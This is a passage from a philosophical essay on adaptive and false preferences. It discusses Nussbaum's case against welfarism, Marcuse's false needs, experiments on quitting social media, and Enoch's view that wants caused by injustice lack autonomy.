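Nussbaum's evidence comes from talking to women in India, and it shows more about how attitudes change. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with such things once they moved into a husband's home. She eventually left him, and she and another woman, Kokila, now spend much of their time helping battered women report their cases to the police.

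Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children with hers and did all the housework. She saw neither arrangement as wrong and didn't waste energy wishing for a different one. Yet Nussbaum also calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity.

Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise their awareness, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation and had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food. When asked what had changed most,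 they immediately answered that they were cleaner.

The programme made these women more discontented, so a government that aimed only at contentment would have had a reason not to run it. But they were glad of the improvements and would not have chosen to go back, much like the people in Elster's account of the Industrial Revolution. Nussbaum's description of their earlier attitudes depends on hindsight, however, and people who have learned to protest may remember themselves as more accepting than they were.

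Nussbaum distinguishes two stages in becoming aware of deprivation. People come to see that their situation is bad, and then that they have a right to a better one. Vasanti had always known that the beatings were bad, but for years she didn't think of them as a violation of her rights. Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh had to go through both stages. The distinction matters because information about nutrition or disease may be enough for the first stage, but someone who knows the effects of malnutrition may still think that men should eat first.

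Nussbaum uses these cases to argue that Elster needs a theory of what people have a right to have in order to tell bad adaptations from healthy ones, such as giving up a childhood dream of singing opera. The early industrial workers whose discontent he admired wanted things that people have a right to have. Elster took a large number of unattainable wants as a sign of autonomy, whereas Nussbaum would ask how far people want what they are entitled to. On this measure Vasanti, who hated being beaten, was a little freer than Jayamma.

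This objection is strong if the question is which adaptations a government should try to prevent or undo, but weaker against Elster's account of autonomy. Someone can come to want what she is entitled to through a process she knows nothing about, and a theory of entitlements doesn't establish whether that want is her own.

### The case against welfarism

Nussbaum's main target is the use of people's preferences to choose basic political principles, such as those in a constitution. One can set out her argument, which draws heavily on Sen's, as follows:

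1. Welfarists judge policy only by people's preferences or happiness.
2. Fear, habit and low expectations can lead people to want very little, or to be content with very little.
3. When this happens, welfarists have no grounds for objecting to the conditions that caused it.
4. But malnutrition and violence are bad for people whether or not they complain.
5. Correcting people's preferences for ignorance and poor reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, and the corrections that would solve it depend on values that do not come from those preferences.
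6. Basic political principles therefore need an independent account of what people should be able to do and be.

Welfarists who count only informed preferences would dispute the claim about corrections. Nussbaum replies in most detail to the philosopher Richard Brandt, who proposed testing desires by *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly reflects on the relevant facts without pressure from authority, rewards or value-laden language, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt discusses a man who grew up poor during the Depression and is now rich, but still eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes to save for his old age. Brandt believes the man's exaggerated desire for money would fade if he understood its origin.

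Nussbaum asks how anyone could tell that the desire for money is exaggerated without a view about how much money is worth. She also doubts that Brandt's procedure is neutral, because protecting people from authority and intimidation expresses a commitment to independence. Brandt could answer that he only predicts which desires would fade and doesn't need to know beforehand which ones should. But then he must accept the results even if a woman still believes, after every session, that she deserves less than her brother.

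Laws and institutions create a further problem, because they influence the preferences that welfarists would use to choose them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. They might have valued the object less if the law had given it to someone else. Using their present preferences to decide who should own it therefore favours the existing arrangement.

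The claim that malnutrition is bad even for someone who doesn't mind it is harder to defend against a welfarist. Nussbaum and Sen mostly appeal to the reader's judgement about particular cases. A welfarist could answer that malnutrition is bad because it causes pain and early death, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. This answer works well enough for the women of Andhra Pradesh, but less well for Jayamma's unequal wage, which might leave none of her desires unsatisfied.

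Nussbaum rejects both pure welfarism, under which Jayamma's acceptance would justify her low pay, and the opposite extreme, pure Platonism, under which the women's own views of the changes in their lives would not count. Her main argument for a list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, bodily integrity and practical reason, does not depend on what people desire. Desire has the smaller roles of helping people discover what belongs on the list and giving it some further support if people who have experienced these opportunities want to keep them. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon had argued that desires matter only because satisfying them brings pleasure or because they draw attention to things that are valuable anyway. Nussbaum replies that respect for people requires giving some weight to what they want.

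### Making the best of a bad situation

The philosopher H. E. Baber objected in a 2007 article that the women in such examples need not have deformed preferences. People who accept bad conditions may simply be choosing the best option they have. If Jayamma takes a low wage over no wage, we can't infer how she would rank the low wage against an equal one. She may have kept quiet because protest was useless or risky. If she would prefer an equal wage but can't get it, a welfarist can explain what is wrong without a list of capabilities.

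This is a good objection to the claim that welfarists have no grounds for criticising the women's conditions. Vasanti always wanted the violence to stop, and the women of Andhra Pradesh were so pleased with the changes that they might well have accepted clean water years earlier if anyone had offered it. Nussbaum can reply that Jayamma thought there was nothing wrong with the arrangements at work and at home, and was not just keeping quiet about them. But Jayamma might still have gladly taken equal pay while believing that she was not owed it. In that case she lacked a belief about justice, and her preference about wages may have been ordinary.

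The disagreement is clearer when someone turns down a real offer. Suppose a woman knows what schooling involves, could have it safely and without cost, and still doesn't want it. A preference welfarist such as Baber has to accept that she may be no worse off without it. Nussbaum holds that the opportunity still matters, but that nobody should force the woman to use it.

### When people reject an item on the list

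Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee capabilities rather than *functionings*, the things people actually do and are. A government should make sure that everyone can get enough food, but a religious person may still choose to fast. This partly answers the charge of paternalism. Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that it is not enough, because a state can leave people free to act on their values and still treat those values as mistaken.

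*Perfectionism* is the view that some things are good for people regardless of what they want. Nussbaum defended a version of it in her early work but later moved to *political liberalism*, the view that principles of justice should be acceptable to people with very different ideas of a good life. Terlazzo argues that perfectionism survives in Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences. Nussbaum proposes that a habitual desire for something on her list should count in social choice but a habitual lack of desire for it should not, so whether a desire counts depends on its content.

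Terlazzo finds a deeper source of the problem in Nussbaum's idea of *internal capability*, the personal development someone needs before they can use an opportunity. A book is no use to a person who has never learned to read. Terlazzo argues that some capabilities also require people to value the activity. A man who has learned to care only about himself can't really show concern for others, however many people he meets. If a capability depends on valuing its object, then anyone who sees no value in an item on the list seems to lack that capability, and so to be unable to reject the item freely.

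Suppose two women think, after years of reflection, that women should not go to university. One grew up where girls had no schools, and the other had an excellent education. If only deprivation makes a preference adaptive, the state will accept the educated woman as an authority on her own good, but will accept the deprived woman as one only if she changes her mind. Terlazzo says this adds insult to the injury she has already suffered. The alternative is to call both preferences adaptive because of their content, which is openly perfectionist.

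Nussbaum never stated this definition of adaptive preference, and Terlazzo presents it as the best reconstruction of her scattered remarks. It is also doubtful, for many items on the list, that people who have an ability must value it. Someone who thinks reading is a waste of time can still read, and a person can have enough food available without thinking that it matters much. In these cases, Nussbaum could accept that the person's view is a settled conviction and still insist that the government keep the opportunity open.

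Terlazzo instead calls a preference adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to keep it after careful reflection in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could then help people identify obstacles to reflection, without implying that those who still disagree with it are wrong. The deprived woman's view could also stop being adaptive without changing. But somebody still has to decide which circumstances are better, and Terlazzo would need to show, without assuming that schooling and safety are good in themselves, that they help people form their own views.

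The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in a 2009 article and her book *The Minority Body* (2016), argues that the charge of adaptive preference can be wrongly applied. Many disabled people report that they are content with their lives and would not choose to lose their disability. Others often discount these reports because they think disabled people have adapted to a misfortune. Barnes objects that this assumes disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. The reports are evidence on that point from the people who know most about living with a disability. If critics may dismiss that evidence because they already think disability is bad, no testimony could change their minds. By the same reasoning, someone who thought it was a misfortune to be gay could dismiss the testimony of every contented gay person.

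Nussbaum could reply by separating a disability from the deprivation that often accompanies it. A deaf woman who is glad to be deaf is in a different position from one who accepts that her town has no school for deaf children. This reply works well for education and political rights. It works less well for the parts of Nussbaum's list that concern the body, such as the ability to use the senses, because by that standard the deaf woman seems to lack something whatever she thinks. Barnes's argument allows us to reject some reports of contentment, but only if we have independent reasons for thinking that the condition is bad. Such reasons are much easier to find for hunger than for deafness.

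### Sen and Nussbaum on a fixed list

Sen has never endorsed a fixed list of central capabilities. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he argues that capabilities, like human rights, must depend on public reasoning that extends beyond national borders. Nussbaum thinks this leaves his approach too vague to support a theory of justice. Some freedoms are trivial or harmful, and some limit others, as when one person's freedom to pollute reduces another's chance of good health. She adds that Sen relies on a list in practice, since he worries about women who do not seek food or health care but never about disappointed basketball players.

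Sen could accept hunger as an obvious case and leave harder ones, such as the importance of play or of contact with nature, for each society to discuss. Discussion would also let disabled people challenge a list that misdescribes their lives. But people who have learned to do without something may not raise it in public. Before the government programme arrived, the women of Andhra Pradesh might have left clean water off a list of their own. Sen expects political activity and paid work to change such perceptions, as the programme did in their village, while Nussbaum would guarantee clean water in the meantime.

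## Marcuse: needs that keep people in their place

Herbert Marcuse (1964) argued in *One-Dimensional Man* that many of the wants of materially comfortable people are *false needs*, which powerful social interests impose on them. Unlike the women of Andhra Pradesh, who lacked clean water and for a long time did not demand it, these people have clean water, a car, a television and a modern kitchen, and want more of the same. They get much of what they want and do well on Sen's measures of nutrition, health and literacy.

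Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Karl Marx and Sigmund Freud. Marx had expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalism as it impoverished them. By the 1960s, workers in the richest countries lived far better than their grandparents had, and few wanted a revolution. Marcuse thought these countries could already free people from most drudgery, but were using their wealth to keep people working, consuming and preparing for war. He used false needs to help explain why so few people objected.

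### Four conditions

Marcuse's definition has two halves, joined by a colon. False needs are those "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression", and they are "the needs which perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He doesn't say whether the second half adds a condition or restates the first. In the next sentence he mentions an effect on people's judgement as well. This gives four possible conditions:

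1. The need comes from outside the person.
2. The interests behind it are interests in repression, meaning that they gain from holding back what the person could become.
3. The need helps to keep toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice going.
4. Satisfying it dulls people's ability to see what is wrong with their society and how they might change it.

A need can't be false merely because it comes from outside the person. Marcuse himself writes that all human needs beyond the biological level "have always been preconditioned". A person who grew up without books would not need novels, but that is no reason to call a reader's need for them false.

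Being created by repressive interests doesn't seem to be enough to make a need false either. Suppose an employer gives his workers televisions, hoping that they will stay at home instead of going to union meetings. The workers see a report about a strike in another town and start one of their own. A repressive interest produced their want for television, but the want has not kept them in their place.

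A harmful effect does not make a need false either. Jayamma, the brick worker in Nussbaum's account, had to feed her children, and that need kept her at a kiln that underpaid women. Marcuse would count the need for food as true, even though it helped to sustain an injustice. Two feuding families' desire for revenge may perpetuate misery and aggressiveness for generations without anybody else gaining from it. If the first half of Marcuse's definition is a real condition, this desire is destructive but not a false need.

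Marcuse's definition of false needs probably doesn't require that they dull people's judgement. He writes that the happiness people get from false needs does not deserve protection *if* it stops them from recognising what is wrong, which leaves room for false needs that don't have this effect. For example, a man may need a car only because car manufacturers have lobbied against buses in his town. He works overtime to pay for it, knows why he has to and campaigns for a bus service. His need keeps him toiling, but it hasn't dulled his judgement.

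The most defensible version of the definition therefore counts a need as false only if it comes from repressive interests and does harm, and it makes an exception for necessities such as food. It does not require a conspiracy. Marcuse sometimes attributes false needs to "vested interests" and sometimes to a whole society whose dominant interest demands repression. This leaves open whether a need's usefulness to the powerful can explain why people have it.

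Marcuse's examples go well beyond what this version supports. He classes as false most of the prevailing needs "to relax, to have fun", to consume as advertisements suggest, and to love and hate what others do. Relaxation is on the list because it makes stupefying work bearable and so prolongs it. But tired people need rest no matter who profits from their work, just as Jayamma's children needed food. Marcuse would have to show that people have learned to need a particular kind of relaxation, and that another kind would leave them less willing to put up with the work.

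### Where a need comes from, and what it does

Shieber (2024), in *Heteronomy, Repression, and Collective Wisdom*, argues that Marcuse's distinction between true and false needs is ambiguous between two readings. One is based on heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, which means living under the direction of something outside oneself. On this reading, a need is false because outside powers produced it, while on the repression reading, it is false because it helps to hold people down.

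Shieber prefers the repression reading. His commentary for the *Journal of Philosophy of Emotion*'s book symposium on Michelle Maiese and Robert Hanna's *The Mind-Body Politic* (2019) draws on what they call the mind-shaping thesis. Roughly, the thesis is that the institutions people live in shape how they think, feel and act. This would count against the heteronomy reading, because if institutions shape everyone's mind, then true needs have outside causes too, and having an outside cause can't be what makes a need false.

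Marcuse's text supports both readings. He calls the development and satisfaction of false needs heteronomous, and says that however much people make these needs their own, they remain "products of a society whose dominant interest demands repression". But he also says that liberation always replaces "one system of pre-conditioning by another". People in a free society would have learned their true needs from that society, so a need does not have to arise independently of society to be true.

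Economists had already debated a milder form of the heteronomy reading. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in rich countries creates many of the wants it satisfies, partly through advertising and partly because people want what their neighbours have. He called this the *dependence effect*. He reasoned that a want created by production is no evidence that the production was urgent, and he thought the United States was neglecting public services in favour of less important private goods. Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 article, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'", that a want can be important even if society produced it. He argued that few needs beyond food, shelter and sex are innate. People would feel no need for literature if nobody had written any, but that doesn't mean literature has little value.

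Hayek's reply shows that we can't infer that a want is unimportant merely from its social origin. It has less force against the repression reading, because a love of novels need not keep anyone in pointless work. But if what matters is that a need represses people, it isn't clear why Marcuse should care whether someone imposed it. A man who decides, after long and independent thought, that he needs to outdo his neighbours could support the same system through his spending as a man who got the idea from an advertisement.

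### Enjoyment and sincerity

Marcuse admits that satisfying a false need can be delightful. He calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness" and discounts it for two reasons. First, other people may suffer for it, and he wants to abolish false needs partly for the sake of "all those whose misery is the price of his satisfaction". A utilitarian could agree, because their misery also counts towards total welfare. The second reason applies even if nobody else suffers. Someone who spends every evening happily in front of the television may never ask whether their dull job still needs doing. They miss the chance of a better life without feeling the loss, so measuring their satisfaction won't reveal it.

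Marcuse also denies that people can make a false need true by identifying with it. Here he disagrees with procedural accounts such as Frankfurt's. He writes that when people spontaneously reproduce the needs society has imposed on them, this "only testifies to the efficacy of the controls".

Marcuse is right that sincerely endorsing a need proves little. If people would come to endorse a need whether or not it was good for them, their endorsement is not evidence that it is good or that it is bad. Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis, might have come to love the game whether or not it suited her, and she still seems better off playing. Marcuse therefore needs another way to show that a need does harm, and he looks for one by comparing what a society does with what it could do.

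### Vital needs and a historical standard

Marcuse gives an unqualified claim to satisfaction only to the *vital* needs: "nourishment, clothing, lodging at the attainable level of culture". He does so because people must meet these before they can realise any others. Other needs, such as someone's need to play the cello, may be genuine rather than false, but their claim on society's resources depends on what else those resources could do, and feeding the hungry comes first.

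This list is much shorter than Nussbaum's list of capabilities, but the standard for meeting these needs rises with the attainable level of culture. An unheated room may have been adequate lodging in a village that was short of fuel, but it would not be in a city that could easily heat every home. Marcuse's reason for giving vital needs priority doesn't fully support this rising standard, because although people can't do much without shelter, they can do a good deal in a cold room.

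Marcuse calls his standard for judging needs historical because it compares a society with its own unused possibilities. To apply it, we ask what would best develop all individuals if society made the best use of its material and intellectual resources. The same need can therefore meet the standard at one time and fail it at another. If everyone must work sixty hours a week to avoid famine, it is realistic to feel a need to work that hard. Once machines can do most of the work, the same need prolongs toil unnecessarily. Marcuse thought that advanced industrial society was approaching the point at which automation could satisfy all vital needs with very little human labour, and that progress beyond this point would require a different kind of society.

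Marcuse insists that much of this can be calculated. Researchers could estimate the least labour that would feed, clothe and house everybody, or how much care a society could provide for the ill and the old. He acknowledges that the enterprise also depends on a value judgement, that human life is worth living or can be made so. Few people would reject that judgement, but they are more likely to disagree about what counts as the best development of individuals. Two planners might agree about the hours of labour and disagree about whether people would develop better by reading philosophy or by going bowling. Marcuse would ultimately leave such questions to the individuals themselves, once they were free to answer. Until then, researchers can use his calculations to identify unnecessary toil, but not to determine which pleasures are false.

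### Identification with society

Some false needs are easy to understand as commands that people have internalized, a process psychoanalysts call *introjection*. A child whose parents punish idleness may grow into an adult who feels guilty on holiday. Marcuse thinks the term no longer fits advanced industrial societies, because it implies a self that exists apart from the commands and may resist them, as the guilty adult can resent their own conscience. He believes that mass production and mass distribution have worn away the private space in which people could form such objections. People now identify directly with their society, which he calls *mimesis*.

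Marcuse attributes much of this to the goods themselves. Suppose a family buys a house in the suburbs. The house commits them to a car, a commute and a steady income, and they soon come to think of themselves as the kind of people who live there. Marcuse writes that people "find their soul in their automobile, hi-fi set, split-level home, kitchen equipment". Nobody has to threaten or deceive the family, because the house really is comfortable. He grants that they have a good way of life, "much better than before", and thinks it works against fundamental change for that reason. Objecting to a system that provides so much looks irrational, even neurotic, and people gradually lose any sense of a gap between what they have and what they could have.

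Elster's fox starts out wanting something he can't get, but on Marcuse's account, society can provide so many satisfactions that people never start to want a different kind of life.

Marcuse argues that people were "preconditioned receptacles of long standing" before radio and television arrived. This is his reply to the objection that he overrates the power of the media, and that people would want much the same things without television or advertising. In his view, the main change since then is that the contrast between satisfied and unsatisfied needs has flattened. If a worker and his boss watch the same programme and visit the same resorts, Marcuse concludes that they share the needs that preserve the existing order, not that classes have disappeared.

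The reply makes his theory harder to test. An experiment showing that advertisements barely affect what people buy would not count against it, since he could say the important conditioning had happened earlier. He also gives little evidence of his own. He says he has rarely given specific references, and suggests that the most telling evidence may come from watching television or listening to AM radio for an hour at a time over a couple of days. Doing so would show what was broadcast, but not how it affected the audience.

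A further problem is that if the identification were complete, nobody could recognise it, including Marcuse and his readers. He doesn't go quite that far. He describes his claims as projections of existing tendencies and as "hypotheses, nothing more", and admits to wavering between the view that advanced industrial society can hold back fundamental change for the foreseeable future and the view that some forces might break through. Agger (1982) finds hope in Marcuse's use of Freud, whose model of personality explains both why false needs persist and why their hold on people's inner lives can never be total. That limit makes the theory more coherent. But if people keep some ability to object, their failure to object to their cars and televisions is at least weak evidence that they don't much mind them.

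### Adorno's doubt and Solinas's charge

Theodor Adorno, another leading member of the Frankfurt School, was as hostile to capitalism as Marcuse but doubted that anyone living under it could tell true needs from false ones. He wrote that the "indistinguishability of genuine and false needs belongs intrinsically to class domination". Nevasto (2019), in *The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno*, calls this the *indistinguishability thesis*. Adorno also held that need is a social category that contains natural drives. A hungry person who wants a hamburger, for instance, has a natural drive and a socially formed taste but feels a single want, and it would be hard to say how much of that want is genuine.

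Nevasto points out that the thesis threatens Adorno's own criticism of capitalism. Adorno complained that capitalism fails to meet even the most basic needs of the poor, and that when it does meet needs, it does so in an alienated and inhuman way. If nobody can tell which needs are genuine, it is unclear how he could know this. Nevasto argues that the apparent contradictions in Adorno's thought can be resolved to a significant extent. The complaint about the poor, at least, seems safe, because one can know that people are hungry without knowing which of their other wants they would keep in a better society.

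Marcuse's claims about vital needs are safe for the same reason, but his claims about consumer goods are not. He nearly concedes this when he writes that in the most developed countries the difference between social and individual needs seems "purely theoretical", and asks whether one can really distinguish the car as a nuisance from the car as a convenience. If one can't, calling the need for a car false is misleading. It would be more accurate to say that the need has good and bad effects, and that a different transport system might keep the good ones.

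The philosopher Marco Solinas (2014) argues in *Sui paradossi della critica esterna* ("On the Paradoxes of External Critique") that Marcuse puts the critic on a separate plane from the people he criticises. This revives the old contrast between the philosopher, who knows the truth, and the foolish masses, who see only appearances. Solinas finds this paternalistic, and also paradoxical, because it cuts the critic off from the people whose real interests he hopes to represent.

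Solinas traces the problem to Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer and therefore revolt. When they became richer instead, Marcuse and his colleagues came to see this almost as a curse, because every rise in living standards made revolution less likely. As Solinas reads him, Marcuse ends up attacking practically any benefit ordinary people get from consumption, and much of the security they get from the welfare state. The category of false needs becomes so wide that it has no clear boundary.

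The complaint about the boundary is fair, but the charge of hostility to comfort is overstated. Marcuse says that liberation would not mean a return to "healthy and robust poverty", and that eliminating waste would leave more wealth to distribute. He also accepts that in poorer countries, the arrival of the system he criticises would mean tremendous progress. He opposes comfort that depends on needless work and preparation for war. Still, he was writing about people who mostly liked their lives, and he gave them few ways to show that he was wrong. If they said they were content, he could attribute their answer to indoctrination.

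Solinas proposes an *immanent critique*, which starts from the wants people already have. He argues that capitalism constantly stimulates desires and promises to fulfil them, but also makes them harder to fulfil and blames individuals for the failure. If advertising makes a young couple want a family home they can't afford, they have a grievance that we can recognise without a theory of false needs. Solinas thinks such desires may lead people to demand change, whereas Marcuse thought they reconciled people to the way things were. But immanent critique explains little about the people who can afford the house, whom Marcuse found most puzzling.

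### Social media that people would rather be without

Marcuse expected that if all advertising and all "indoctrinating media of information and entertainment" disappeared, people would fall into a "traumatic void" in which they would have a chance to think. He suggested that the system might begin to disintegrate. Nobody has run that experiment, but economists have paid people to give up individual social media platforms.

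Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among those who would accept less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and compared them with the rest. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their reported well-being rose by a modest 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app over a fifth less than the comparison group.

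The lasting reduction in Facebook use suggests that some people had needed it less than they thought, which fits Marcuse's view that people can be attached to things they could do without. But there was no traumatic void, perhaps because people could turn on the television instead. It also isn't clear that they became better able to see what was wrong with their society. They followed the news less closely, but Marcuse, who described the free press as censoring itself, would not have taken that as a sign that they understood society less.

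*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment that looked for signs of addiction in about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid one group to cut down on social media for three weeks. This group reduced its use by nearly an hour a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used social media about 20 minutes a day less than people who had not been paid. This suggests that using social media is partly a habit. The researchers also let some participants set limits on their own future screen time, which cut use by about 16%. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to restrict themselves. Using a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

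Participants who set limits were doing what Elster calls precommitment. They wanted to scroll and also wanted to scroll less, so they could still criticize their own wants, an ability Marcuse thought people were losing. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between people's wants rather than identification with a want imposed on them.

Habit and weak self-control can lead people to use things they would rather be without, and so can the fact that everyone else uses them. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies this second cause among users of a platform. The usual way to measure what a product is worth to someone is to ask what they would pay for it, or accept for giving it up, while other people go on using it. This leaves out any harm the product does to those who don't use it. If being the only one without Instagram is miserable,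 people will pay to have it even if they wish it had never existed.

The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they might later receive a real, randomly chosen offer, and would receive it only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept. The policy brief Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, gives the average answers of students who used each platform:

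| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| The student, when the researchers are also asking others to deactivate | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on their own access when others kept theirs. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred everyone on campus, themselves included, to be off the platform. Among students who didn't use the platforms, 83% of those without TikTok and 56% of those without Instagram would have paid to have everyone deactivate. Users who wished for this but stayed on most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason (40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram).

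The result for Instagram is less clear than the average suggests, since fewer than half of its users would have paid to be rid of it. The TikTok result also depends on the question. 60% of its users would have preferred a campus without it for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. By comparison, only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social side. The sample included only college students aged 18 or over, so the figures may not hold for children or older adults.

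None of these answers requires a distorted preference. A student can consistently rank the options as follows:

nobody uses it ≻ everyone uses it ≻ everyone uses it except me.

Each student can choose only between the last two, so they all use the platform, and their behaviour can't reveal the first preference. A welfarist can therefore criticise the situation by pointing to what students already want, without calling any of their wants false.

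Of all this evidence, the trap comes closest to Marcuse's account. He described a "rat race of catching up with one's peers", in which each person's purchases put pressure on everyone else. Non-users also suffer some of the harm from satisfying other people's wants, as he would have expected. The platforms have an interest in keeping people hooked, and Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings particularly strengthen the case for restricting design features that exploit the fear of being left out. But the platforms' interest in profit doesn't show that they have an interest in repression, and Bursztyn and colleagues did not examine whether TikTok keeps people in needless work or makes them less likely to resist injustice.

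The students also differ from Marcuse's contented consumers because many of them know they are in a trap and would pay to get out. Marcuse worried most about needs that people don't want to lose. Asking people what they would pay to be rid of a product can't detect such needs, because someone with such a need would give the same answer as someone who simply likes the product.

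## Whether an unjust history disqualifies a want

Marcuse thought people can't make a false need their own by embracing it. Liberals have reason to resist this, because they give so much weight to consent. If Nina lets a friend keep her coat, the friend isn't stealing it. An official would be treating Nina like a child if he cancelled the gift on the ground that she couldn't really have wanted to make it.

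But liberals also have reason to distrust some consent. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed suppressing it by force, since the women had entered their marriages voluntarily. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) calls this a rare failure by Mill, because Mill treated the women's consent as settling the matter without asking how they had come to give it. Enoch writes as a liberal who wants to keep what is right in the idea of false consciousness.

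He divides autonomy into two values. *Nonalienation* means that what happens to a person fits their deep commitments, and *sovereignty* means that the person has the last word. His argument about unjust histories concerns nonalienation, and he leaves open how far sovereignty should protect a choice that fails his test.

### The woman who starves herself

Enoch takes his main case from the philosopher Natalie Stoljar, who drew on reports by Serene Khader. A young woman grows up in a very conservative society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same and prefers it that way. Unlike Sen's mother, who gives her share to hungry children, this woman gives up food that the men could easily do without.

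Other women might behave as she does for different reasons. One may fear that her neighbours will shun her if she takes a full portion. She is choosing the best of her bad options, and would gladly eat more if she could do so without being shunned. Another may wrongly believe that men fall ill on ordinary portions, and would change her mind if a doctor explained that they don't. Enoch's woman would turn down an equal share even if nobody minded and she knew the facts. He admits that outsiders will often struggle to tell these women apart.

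Enoch thinks that her preference is not fully hers, and he looks for a test that explains why.

### Harmony, reflection and content

Harry Frankfurt's test compares a person's desires with their desires about those desires. An addict who takes a drug but wishes he didn't crave it fails the test, as would a wife who goes hungry and hates herself for wanting to. But Enoch's woman would pass if she wanted to go without, wanted to be a wife who wants this, and had no rebellious thought at any level. Enoch finds this backwards, because the most thoroughly oppressed woman then counts as more autonomous than one who still has doubts.

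Frankfurt could accept the result. If nothing in the woman objects, he might say, then she has no hidden self that anyone could have overridden, and the arrangement is wrong for some other reason. Enoch describes this as "oppression's absolute victory" and would accept it only if he had no alternative. His reluctance is a reason to keep looking for one, but it doesn't refute Frankfurt.

John Christman's test of 1991 looks at how the desire developed. As Mele (1993) sets out in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

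1. they did not resist its development when they attended to the process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
2. this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose the woman realises that she learned the habit from her mother and is grateful for the lesson. She seems to pass Christman's test, just as the Deferential Wife could pass Bruckner's. Christman's supporters could appeal to his second condition and say that an oppressive upbringing inhibits reflection. But she may reflect well, using standards she learned along with the habit. To disqualify those standards, Christman would have to distinguish upbringings that distort people's standards from those that merely supply them, and it's hard to see how he could do that without judging which upbringings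 are just.

Christman has accepted that a person can be both oppressed and autonomous. Enoch suspects that Christman does so largely to stop governments from using an oppressive history as an excuse to interfere. If so, the two may agree about the danger of such interference and disagree mainly about how to use the word "autonomy".

One could instead list the influences that spoil a want, such as coercion and manipulation, but the list might not cover the woman, who may only have copied people she loved. Enoch also doubts that anyone can define coercion without moral terms. A mugger and a shopkeeper both make people pay for something they want, and the difference is that the mugger's victim was already entitled to walk away unharmed. Even a complete list would not explain why these influences spoil a want and others don't.

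One might instead say that a preference like the woman's can't be autonomous because of its content, since starving so that someone else can overeat is plainly bad for her. Enoch gives two main arguments against this. First, if somebody uses unjust means to replace a person's bad wants with good ones, he thinks the new wants lack autonomy even though their content is fine. Second, he thinks a person could hold any want freely. He would not call it a failure of autonomy if a woman went hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society where nobody expects it of wives.

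Some readers may find starvation too extreme an example for that second argument. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a less extreme one, the Angel in the House whom Virginia Woolf described in a 1931 essay. If there was chicken, the Angel took the leg, and if there was a draught, she sat in it. If a man in a fairly equal society reached the same preferences through reflection, people might find him strange, even rather admirable, but they probably wouldn't doubt that the preferences were his own.

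None of this counts against Nussbaum's claim that malnutrition is bad for people whatever they want. Enoch's arguments show only that the content of a want doesn't settle whether it is the person's own.

### Injustice as a cause

The self-starving woman wants the same thing as the loving wife, but unlike the wife, she learned to want it from people who were wronging her. Enoch concludes that a person's want lacks autonomy when injustice toward that person helped cause it in an appropriate way. By injustice he means conditions that violate the person's own rights or entitlements.

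Enoch illustrates the idea by changing the fable. Elster's fox loses interest in grapes that merely hang too high, so no one has wronged it. In Enoch's version, the grapes belong to the fox and are within easy reach until Aesop takes them away because he needs a story. If the fox then comes to prefer going without grapes, Enoch says, its new preference is nonautonomous.

Enoch's reason is that people who act on such wants do not author their own lives. He compares them to pawns in someone else's game, because their oppressors shape their lives by shaping what they want. He acknowledges that authorship is a metaphor, that he has no full analysis of it, and that he would have to abandon his account if a convincing analysis went against it. He also doesn't claim to have defined autonomy, since a want can fall short of it in other ways, for instance because the person disowns the want or because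 it rests on a false belief.

Autonomy comes in degrees on this account. A want is less autonomous if the injustice behind it was more serious or played a larger part compared with other causes. A want may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it anyway.

### Which causal routes count

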